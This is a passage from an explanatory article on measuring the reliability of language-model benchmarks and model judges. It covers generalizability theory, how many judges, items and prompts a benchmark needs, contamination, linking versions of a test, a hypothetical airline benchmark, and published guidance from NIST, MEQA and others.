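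Three of the nine judges were included only to test the method: a deliberately weak model, an outdated one, and a second copy of another judge reached through a different provider. Anand therefore also reports results for the six current judges alone. In the table, the ceiling is the highest Eρ² that one judge could reach with unlimited items, and "judges needed" is the number required to reach an Eρ² of 0.8 with 30 items and three runs.

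| Item set | Ceiling, nine judges | Ceiling, six current judges | Judges needed, from the nine | Judges needed, from the six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 | 25 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 | 7 | 3 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 | 2 | 1 |
| Screened items | 0.746 | 0.929 | 2 | 1 |

The algebra implies that there is a ceiling, but its height has to be estimated from data, and the estimate is uncertain. For MT-Bench with the six current judges, the 95% interval is 0.68 to 0.87, so one judge might reach 0.8 after all.

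With one judge and each set's usual number of items, the minimum detectable difference ranged from 0.41 to 1.24 points on the five-point scale. Anand also converted 60 improvements from published papers to the same scale, and their median was 0.28 points. All 17 of the improvements on MT-Bench were smaller than its minimum detectable difference of 0.54 points at 80 items.

This doesn't show that the improvements were imaginary, and the comparison may be too harsh. Most of the 60 papers used tests that Anand did not measure. The minimum also averages over all pairs of systems, while many papers compare a model with a slightly altered version of itself. Two such models probably share most of their quirks, so the noise in their difference should be smaller, as Wang also expects. The minimum also includes error from the choice of judge, which doesn't apply if a paper claims only that one named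 judge prefers the new model. Without that error, Anand's figures imply a minimum of about 0.25 points for MT-Bench. The median improvement among the 17 was 0.17, so most would still fall below the minimum.

For a benchmark builder, the most useful result may be how to divide a fixed number of judgments among items, judges and runs. With 120 judgments per system on MT-Bench, 30 items and four judges gave the smallest error. With 1,080 judgments, the best split was 108 items and ten judges. A single run was best for every total. These splits account for the disagreement among nine judges, so a panel of similar judges would need fewer judges.

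### Changing how the judge scores

The general rubric turned out to be a poor way to use MT-Bench. When Anand switched to the benchmark's own instructions, its ten-point scale and its reference answers for mathematics, reasoning and coding, the share of variance due to differences between systems rose from 4.8% to 8.4%. The single-judge ceiling rose from 0.623 to 0.798, and the number of judges needed fell from 18 to 3. Both sets of figures come from the same 38 systems, 33 items and eight judges. (It is a coincidence that 0.798 is also the ceiling for the six current judges with the general rubric.)

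Near a ceiling, raising reliability by adding items takes a great many more items. With MT-Bench's protocol, reaching a reliability of 0.75 takes either two judges and 30 items or one judge and 77 items. Reaching 0.78 takes either three judges and 30 items or one judge and 209 items, and with one judge no number of items reaches 0.80.

Pairwise judging raised the ceiling much further. Four judges compared each system's answer with one from GPT-4o-mini and chose the better one, and Anand ran every comparison in both orders. The judges hardly differed in which systems they favoured, and the ceiling was 0.986, with an interval from 0.934 to 1.000. Without the oldest models, it was still at least 0.954. Only 11 systems had complete data, and Anand did not run the rubric with just these four judges, so some of the gain could come from the choice of judges. Still, it is probably easier to choose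 the better of two answers than to mark each one consistently.

The drawback is position bias, as the same system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. If a benchmark always shows the tested system first, a constant bonus raises every win rate without changing the ranking, so it contributes only to absolute error. But the bonus varied between systems, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points and a maximum of 25, and this variation can change the ranking. Some of it must be due to chance, since there were only 24 items. Running both orders and averaging the results removes the bias but requires twice as many comparisons.

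Small differences can go undetected even when the ceiling is high. With one judge, the minimum detectable difference in win rate was about 10 points, even with the 500 items of Arena-Hard or the 805 of AlpacaEval 2. The median improvement among 53 published win-rate comparisons was 7 points, and 37 fell below the minimum.

### Choosing items that separate the systems

Adding judges and items reduces error, and using better items can also increase the differences between models. To build the screened set, Anand gave 71 candidate items to five systems, had GPT-4.1 score the answers, and kept the 38 items on which the systems' scores differed most. GPT-4.1 was not one of the nine judges in the main study, so the screening did not merely select items that suited one of those judges.

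On the 30 screened items Anand used, the variance between systems was 0.456, compared with 0.044 on MT-Bench. But the model-by-item variance was also higher, at 0.474 compared with 0.286. Items that separate systems sharply often favour systems that are weaker overall. With all nine judges, the screened set had a lower ceiling than Arena-Hard, whose makers had not used this method.

Screening worked worst for comparing frontier models, where most builders would want it. Among ten current frontier models, differences between systems made up only 1.9% of the variance on the screened items, compared with 2.8% on MT-Bench and 15.7% on Arena-Hard. Screening seems to have selected items that separate weak systems from strong ones. A builder who wants to rank the newest models should probably screen with similarly capable models and then test the items on other models, because a few systems can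 differ on an item by luck.

Screening also changes what the benchmark covers. Anand describes the set as a measuring instrument that does not represent any particular range of tasks. If a benchmark is meant to reflect what lawyers or programmers do, the builder can screen within each topic and keep the mix of topics fixed.

### Fixed and sampled facets

Because the MT-Bench ceiling depends so much on the panel, an Eρ² means little without a list of the judges it covers. Removing only the outdated judge raised the ceiling from 0.600 to 0.649, and removing only the weak one raised it to 0.691. A builder should not search for the panel with the highest figure, since judges from one company may agree because they share the same tastes. In a separate test of five open models, Anand found that judges from different model families disagreed 2.17 times as much as judges from the same family.

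The worked example treated the judges as a sampled, or random, facet. If the benchmark will always use the same judge, the facet is fixed, and the model-by-judge component moves from the error variance to the true variance. At 100 items, Eρ² is then (4 + 1) / (5 + 0.9) = 0.85, and at 1,000 items it is 0.98. Fixing the judge removes the ceiling on Eρ², but the coefficient then no longer supports any claim that another judge would agree with the ranking.

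Zhu and colleagues use an intermediate version in which their five judges are the whole population. The judge error is then zero if all five take part. If only three do, it is half what it would be with three judges drawn from an unlimited population.

The same choice applies to items. NIST's *New Report*, published in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the benchmark's own questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider set of questions they represent. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A benchmark of famous unsolved problems might reasonably treat its items as fixed, because people care about those particular problems. That reason does not apply to a general test of science knowledge, whose questions are meant to represent a wider set.

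Some leaderboards have unstated fixed facets. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reanalysed Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks. The benchmark's published intervals reflect only reruns of those tasks. These intervals separated 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models, but separated none once they also allowed for the choice of tasks and scaffold.

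Collecting more data can even make such intervals more misleading. In simulations with data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, Messing calculated ordinary 95% intervals from one judge and one prompt. With 2,000 comparisons, only 78% of the intervals contained the average over the full set of judges and prompts. This was fewer than with 100 comparisons, because the extra comparisons narrowed the intervals around one judge's opinion.

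### When the answer is the object of measurement

Many studies that apply generalizability theory to language models measure something other than the models, so the variance percentages they report do not apply to a leaderboard. Messing examined 141 answers from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, to see how precisely three judges could estimate the share of safe answers. Differences in the judges' overall strictness made up 43.8% of the variance in that estimate, and the wording of the judging prompt less than 0.5%.

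Those figures measure absolute error. Most of the 43.8% would cancel in a ranking, because a strict judge is strict with every model. Messing acknowledges that the analysis omits the model-by-judge component, which sets Anand's ceiling. Both studies recommend more judges, but for different reasons. In Messing's calculation, the returns diminish quickly. Going from one judge and one prompt to three of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five prompts and eight runs would cut it by only about 5% more, at 120 times the original cost.

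Song, Lee and Jiao (2025), in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, studied the reliability of students' essay scores. Two people and seven language models marked 120 essays in Chinese by 30 students. The human raters were more reliable overall, and combining human and AI marks improved reliability. Because the study was designed to measure students, an essay question that suits one student better than another is a source of error. The study does not estimate how well the essays would rank language models.

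Variation that counts as error in one study can be what another study is meant to measure. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had 16 models rate transcripts of mathematics lessons and compared the ratings with how much the pupils had learned. The choice of model and prompt explained only 15% of the variation in the errors, so a school that wants better ratings will probably not gain much by switching models. But part of that 15% comes from differences in accuracy between models, which is what someone ranking them wants to measure.

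The tutorial on rating language learners' replies, *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, demonstrates the whole procedure on simulated data. Three models rated 120 replies, using four prompts and five runs. Repeated runs of the same set-up agreed closely, with a typical Krippendorff's alpha of 0.93, but the Eρ² of a single rating was much lower because it also accounts for disagreement between prompts and models.

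| Prompts | Rating models | Runs | Ratings per reply | Eρ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 12 | 0.93 |

The same procedure works for a benchmark, but the figures for the learners don't apply there. Differences in quality between the learners' replies accounted for 67.5% of the variance in single ratings, so a dozen ratings were plenty. In Anand's data, differences between systems accounted for less than 5% of the variance on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.

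The tutorial's simulated models also gave longer replies higher marks than people did. This bias did not show up in any of the reliability or agreement figures, and it raised Eρ², because a preference that all the raters share is counted as a real difference between replies. Anand found a similar limit with real summaries. Going from 10 items and one judge to 50 items and nine judges raised Eρ² from 0.71 to 0.96, but the rank correlation with experts rose only from 0.60 to 0.71.

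### Too few models

The number of models limits how precisely anyone can estimate Eρ², however many items and judges there are. In the worked example, the variance of the observed scores is 5.9. If that figure comes from ten models and the scores are normally distributed, the 95% interval for the variance runs from 2.8 to 19.7. Even if the error variance of 1.9 were known exactly, the 95% interval for Eρ² would run from 0.32 to 0.90. With 42 models, it would still run from 0.52 to 0.80.

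The minimum detectable difference avoids most of this problem because it does not include the variance between models. In Anand's data, its uncertainty was about ±7%, while the interval for the variance between systems was wider than the estimate. This makes the minimum detectable difference the better main measure for a builder with only a few models. It is also easier for readers to use because they can compare it directly with the gap between two scores. Estimating it still requires enough judges, since two or three provide little information about how much judges in general disagree.

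### Prompts that nobody sampled

The formulas treat the prompts in a study as a random sample, but in practice someone wrote four of them. In generalizability theory, a facet also counts as random if researchers want to generalise beyond the levels they used, according to *Modern applications of cross-classified random effects models in social and behavioral research*. This defines what the coefficient is supposed to describe, but it doesn't make the four prompts typical of what users write.

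The choice of prompt wordings can greatly change the share of variance due to prompts, as Messing's test of MMLU, the multiple-choice benchmark, shows. Four wordings gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%, and prompts accounted for 2.7% of the variance in the estimated accuracy. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many answers ran on until the software cut them off. Counting those answers as wrong would have raised the share due to prompts to 70%. Messing excluded this wording because it broke the rule that every version must ask for the same answer format. The rule is sensible, but a builder interested in users who forget to specify a format would have to keep the fifth wording.

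Four wordings are too few for a good estimate, even if they are suitable. In the tutorial, the component for differences in prompt severity was 0.053, with an interval from 0.016 to 0.996. The tutorial recommends six to ten wordings, with the rubric held constant and two experts checking that they are equivalent. Real user requests would be a better source of wordings where a builder can get them.

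The prompts given to the tested models are another source of variation. On MT-Bench, the prompt set-ups accounted for 55.7% of the variance between Anand's systems. When Anand took the model rather than the system as the object of measurement, the nine-judge ceiling fell from 0.600 to 0.404. With only three set-ups, the exact figure is uncertain. If a builder can't say which other prompts a set is meant to represent, it is safer to treat the prompts as fixed, publish them, and limit the claim to the average over those wordings.

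## Designing and reporting a benchmark when the aims conflict

A builder who fixes the prompt gets a score that others can repeat, but learns nothing about how other wordings would affect the score. Builders face similar conflicts when they decide how alike the items should be, how hard to make them and whether to publish them.

### One prompt or many

Suppose a model's score has a standard deviation of 3 points between wordings and 0.6 points between reruns of one wording, and the builder can do only five runs. If all five use the same wording, the standard error of the average is 0.6/√5 = 0.27 points. If each uses a different wording, it is √((3² + 0.6²)/5) = 1.37 points. The single wording looks more precise only because its standard error leaves out the variation between wordings.

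A score averaged over five wordings is no harder to repeat than a score from one. If the builder publishes the wordings and another team runs the same five, the averages will differ only because of run-to-run variation, which is 0.27 points for each team, as before. Repeatability requires a fixed list of prompts, but the list can be long. *MEQA*, the framework for judging question-and-answer benchmarks, gives top marks for comparability if every model gets the same prompts, and for prompt diversity if there are at least 50 prompts per task. Giving every model the same published list of 50 prompts per task meets both criteria. But with 50 prompts, a 500-item benchmark needs 25,000 answers from each model. A single prompt is still reasonable if the product will only ever use that one, or if each answer is a long agent task.

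Giving every model the same prompt can also be unfair. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from public bodies in nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators always to mark every model's answers in the same way. But they may need different prompts to find out what each model can do, because a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about its ability. The builder can then standardise the effort, for example by allowing twenty attempts to improve each model's prompt on practice items. The guidance also recommends documenting every change and its effect.

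### Similar or varied items

Similar items raise internal consistency, and copies raise it most of all. Take the invented table of five models and six items, for which Cronbach's alpha is 0.53. Now add a copy of every item, and assume that each model gets the same result on the copy. Every total doubles, so the item variances add up to 2.24 and the variance of the totals is 8:

alpha = 12/11 × (1 − 2.24/8) = 0.79

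| Version of the test | Items | Alpha | Spearman–Brown prediction for new, equivalent items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Every item twice | 12 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Every item three times | 18 | 0.86 | 0.77 |

The copies add no information, yet they raise alpha more than new items would, because alpha treats agreement between items as a sign of ability. If M2 solved item 5 by luck, it gets credit for the same luck twice, and the formula counts the matching scores as consistency.

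Real benchmarks are more likely to contain near-duplicates, such as five refund problems that differ only in the amounts. Models won't get identical results on all five, so the inflation is smaller. The remedy is to score each family of near-duplicates as one item, using the share of its problems solved. In the example, this brings alpha back to 0.53. Margins of error should also be based on the number of families.

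Near-duplicate items show whether a model can solve a type of problem consistently, and MEQA recommends including some to check whether human or model graders are consistent. A benchmark with a narrow purpose, such as testing refund calculations, should also have fairly similar items.

A broader claim needs more varied items. The International Network notes that diverse items reduce the risk that a quirk shared by the items affects the results. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, gives the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to work with. A benchmark built from AIME problems would not predict how models handle larger numbers. According to the review, 12.3% of benchmarks took their items entirely from datasets that happened to be available, and another 27.0% did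 so in part.

Ordinary alpha is lower when a test covers varied topics, especially if the test is short. For example, suppose a test has five items on refunds and five on bookings, each with a variance of 0.20. If items on the same topic have a covariance of 0.05 and items on different topics are unrelated, alpha is 0.56. Stratified alpha, which calculates the error within each topic and then combines the results, is 0.63. Stratified alpha suits a benchmark whose mix of topics is deliberate and will stay the same.

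### Items that separate models and items every model should pass

In the earlier example of four models and five items, every model solved item 1, and KR-20 was 0.81. If the builder deletes item 1, every model's total falls by one. The ranking and the gaps between the models stay the same, but KR-20 rises to 4/3 × (1 − 0.875/2.5) = 0.87. A builder who tries to maximise the coefficient will therefore delete the items that every model solves.

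That is sensible for a ranking, because such items cost money without separating the models. The International Network likewise warns that benchmarks that are too easy or too hard are useless for comparing models. But a safety evaluation, as Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) describes it, tests whether the model did the right thing, given a specific input. Someone approving a model needs to know that it never sends a refund to the wrong customer, even if every competitor also passes that test.

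A benchmark can include both must-pass tasks and hard ones if it reports their scores separately. In a combined score, a model that fails six must-pass tasks can make up for them by solving six more of the hard ones. Old, saturated benchmarks can also be useful as must-pass tests if the models haven't memorised the answers.

### Public or fresh items

Anyone can rerun a public benchmark that never changes, inspect its questions and check its answer key for mistakes. Ghosh and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* that private methods, code and data are harder for outsiders to scrutinise.

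Benchmark items may leak into training data and inflate scores. If a model has a true accuracy of 70% and has memorised the answers to a tenth of the items, its expected score is 73%. Bean and colleagues say that contamination is likely even when developers act in good faith. They also describe a slower form, in which researchers keep methods that raise scores on a popular benchmark until those methods suit the benchmark better than the ability it represents.

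Under MEQA, a benchmark gets high marks for memorisation if its questions are private and for reproducibility if its dataset is public. A builder can partly avoid this conflict by describing the data clearly enough for others to recreate it, which also earns a high mark for reproducibility. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST withholds data in its AI Technology Evaluation, which prevents models from being exposed to the test data in advance.

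Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some items private. A builder can then compare scores on public and private items from the same source. Suppose a model scores 82% on 300 public items and 74% on 300 private ones, while other models do about equally well on both. The 95% margin on the 8-point gap is about ±6.6 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance alone and the builder should suspect a leak. With 100 items in each set, the margin would be ±11.4 points, and chance could plausibly explain the same gap.

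### Linking a new version to the old scale

Fresh items also make scores harder to compare, because 70% on this year's questions may be better or worse than 70% on last year's. Testing companies solve this by linking the versions. They often repeat some old questions, called anchor items, in the new test and use them to work out how the difficulty has changed. For AI benchmarks, anchors are risky because old questions are the most likely to have leaked. If newer models have memorised the anchors, they look more able than they are, and the builder concludes that the rest of the new test is harder than it is. Anchors therefore need to stay private, and the builder should drop any that have become much easier relative to the others.

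Benchmark builders can also store downloadable models and test them, unchanged, on both versions of the benchmark, which is impossible with people.

| Stored model | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 34% |
| B | 50% | 42% |
| C | 60% | 50% |
| D | 70% | 58% |
| E | 80% | 66% |

The average falls from 60 to 50, and each 8-point step on the new version corresponds to 10 points on the old one. A new model that scores 70% on the new version would therefore have scored about

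60 + (10/8) × (70 − 50) = 85%

on the old one. Without linking, it would seem to be worse than model E.

Real scores would not line up so neatly, and a conversion based on only five models would be uncertain. The new model also scores higher than any of the stored ones, so the formula has to extrapolate. This will often happen with the newest models, so the builder should keep adding strong models to the stored set. Errors also build up with each link. If each link has an independent standard error of 1 point, a chain of four links has a standard error of 2 points.

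### One customer-service benchmark, three specifications

A hypothetical airline wants to test AI agents on refunds, bookings and complaints. A script checks whether the agent made the right change in the database, and a model judge marks the reply to the customer. An agent completes a task only if both the change and the reply are right. All the models use the same scaffold. The table gives a different specification for each of three purposes.

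| | Rank models | Decide whether one model reaches 90% | Let others check a published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 1,000 unpublished tasks with a fixed mix of topics, hard enough to separate current models | 600 recent customer requests chosen at random, plus 300 must-pass tasks | 500 public tasks that never change |
| Runs | One per task, plus a second run of 200 tasks | One per request in each of three conditions, and one per must-pass task | Ten by the original team and five by the checking team |
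| Prompts | Five system prompts, rotated over the tasks | The airline's own system prompt, with requests as written, reworded, and with tool faults | One published prompt |
| Judges | Three, rotated over the tasks | One, checked against people; people mark the must-pass tasks | One downloadable model, at a fixed version |
| Summary statistic | Difference between two models, with its 95% margin | Requests completed in the worst condition, and must-pass failures | Difference between the two teams' average scores |
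| What counts as failure | The margin is wider than ±3 points | Fewer than 553 of 600 completed in any condition, or any must-pass failure | The averages differ by more than 1.5 points |

In the ranking version, the benchmark itself can fail. If two models get different results on 15% of the tasks, the standard error of the gap between them is about √(0.15/1,000) = 1.2 points, which gives a margin of ±2.4 points. That leaves some room for error from prompts and judges, which the builder would estimate with a pilot study and the design calculations described earlier. On any one task, all the models get the same prompt and judge.

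The ranking tasks would be unsuitable for approving a model, because the builder chose them for their difficulty. A model that completes 70% of them might complete 95% of ordinary requests. The version with a threshold therefore uses a random sample of real requests.

The airline sets the pass mark at 553 of 600, or 92.2%, to allow for chance. A model with a true success rate of exactly 90% would reach it only about 4% of the time. A lenient judge could still pass a poor model. If the model's only failures are bad replies and the judge accepts a tenth of them, a true success rate of 88% would appear as 89.2%. The airline should estimate this error from replies that people have graded and correct for it.

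A model that fails one in a hundred must-pass tasks has only a 5% chance of passing all 300. If it fails one in a thousand, it has a 26% chance of being rejected, though an airline with a million customers might find even a one-in-a-thousand failure rate too high.

For the published score, suppose the original team's ten runs have a standard deviation of 1.2 points. The margin for the difference between its average and the average of the checking team's five runs is

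2.26 × 1.2 × √(1/10 + 1/5) = 1.5 points

where 2.26 is the multiplier for a standard deviation estimated from ten runs. This margin covers only run-to-run variation, so a larger difference needs an explanation. A smaller one confirms the score on these 500 tasks, which NIST calls benchmark accuracy, but does not show how the model would do on others.

The three versions can share some work. For example, after a year the builder could replace the ranking tasks and publish the old ones for others to rerun.

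### What published guidance recommends

MEQA has eight criteria, one of them reliability, and divides them into 44 sub-criteria that evaluators score from 1 to 5. For reliability, the evaluators check whether the builder shared the models' answers, reported the settings and used suitable statistics, such as several runs and confidence intervals. They also score three coefficients:

| Coefficient | Low score | High score |
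|---|---|---|
| Test-retest correlation of the scoring method | Below 0.7 | Above 0.9 |
| Cronbach's alpha | Below 0.6 | Above 0.8 |
| Kappa or intraclass correlation between raters | Below 0.4 | Above 0.75 |

Three people used the framework to score nine cybersecurity benchmarks, whose averages ranged from 2.7 to 3.6. Most did well on reproducibility and comparability but badly on prompt robustness and reliability. The overall average is less useful than the scores on each criterion, because a benchmark may have a good reason to score low on one of them. The airline's private ranking tasks, for example, would lose marks for data access.

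The review by Bean and colleagues is mainly about validity, but its checklist also covers error. They recommend that builders justify the sample size, give uncertainty estimates for all main scores and preserve disagreement when labels are subjective. Only 16.0% of the 445 benchmarks they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. That figure depends on the judgment of the reviewers, who coded 46 of the papers twice and reached an average chance-corrected agreement of 0.52 over 30 questions. Even if the figure is somewhat off, most builders clearly skip this step. The checklist does not include a reliability coefficient, so a builder could follow all of it without finding out whether other items would rank the models the same way.

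Bean and colleagues do not expect every benchmark to satisfy every point on the checklist. They suggest publishing the completed checklist with an explanation for each point skipped, which would suit builders who had to choose between conflicting aims.

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation released a draft of a voluntary guide, AI 800-2, on January 30, 2026, and accepted comments until March 31. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the guide covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results.

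In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers argue that reliability should be an objective alongside capability. The NIST draft treats the number of runs per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, but they want repeated runs to be a basic requirement. They also want evaluators to vary the prompts and the environment, record how confident agents are, and report the worst outcomes as well as the average. They think published claims should state whether a person will supervise the system, since 90% accuracy may be enough for an assistant but not for an agent working alone.

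The comment's advice is good for anyone deploying an agent, but less suitable as a rule for all benchmarks. Someone ranking models usually gains more from new tasks than from reruns, so the draft is right to treat the number of runs as a trade-off in that case. Following all of the advice would also not show whether a different set of tasks would change the ranking.

NIST does not appear to have finalized AI 800-2 by early December 2026. Its list of recent news doesn't mention a final version, and the International Network's July guidance still links to the draft. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a separate draft, numbered SP 2400-801, on November 24, so the final AI 800-2 might also appear under a new number.

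### Is an alpha above 0.8 good enough?

Reviewers can apply fixed cut-offs quickly to many benchmarks, and builders can't lower a fixed standard after seeing their results. But MEQA gives no reason for choosing 0.8, and benchmarks with the same alpha can have very different amounts of error.

| Standard deviation of the models' scores | Alpha | 95% margin on the difference between two models |
|---|---|---|
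| 10 points | 0.80 | ±12.4 points |
| 2 points | 0.80 | ±2.5 points |
| 1 point | 0.50 | ±2.0 points |

The benchmark in the last row measures the models more precisely than the other two, but its alpha, a measure of internal consistency, would be low because the models are so close together. Adding weak models, copying items or deleting items that every model passes would raise alpha without making the benchmark any better at comparing the leading models.

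Even when alpha estimates reliability well, whether 0.8 is enough depends on the decision. At that reliability, if true scores and errors follow normal distributions, the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen models is the better one 85% of the time. That may be fine for deciding which models to try first, but a company about to sign a long contract would probably want better odds.

It makes more sense to set a limit on the error, in score points, before collecting the data. The airline's limit of ±3 points, for example, determines which differences the benchmark should detect. A cut-off for alpha can still serve as a warning. If alpha is below 0.6, the builder should find out whether the items are noisy, the topics are unrelated or the models are nearly equal.

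### A reporting template

A builder who wants to call a benchmark reliable can replace the word with a short statement:

*We repeated [what, and how many times]. We varied [conditions] and kept [conditions] fixed. We compared [models and their range of scores]. The error was [size in score points, or the chance of a wrong decision].*

The table fills it in for the airline, with invented results.

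| | Ranking | Threshold | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| We repeated | 200 of the 1,000 tasks, once | 600 requests, in three conditions | All 500 tasks, ten times; a second team did so five times |
| We varied | Tasks, five system prompts and three judges | Requests, their wording and tool faults | The run, the team and its computers |
| We kept fixed | The scaffold and the mix of topics | The system prompt, scaffold and judge | The tasks, prompt, scaffold, judge and code |
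| We compared | Eight named models, scoring 61% to 74% | One named model with a 90% threshold | Two teams' scores for one named model |
| The error was | ±2.8 points on the difference between two models | At most a 4% chance of passing a model that completes 90% of requests in its worst condition | ±1.5 points on the difference between the teams' averages |
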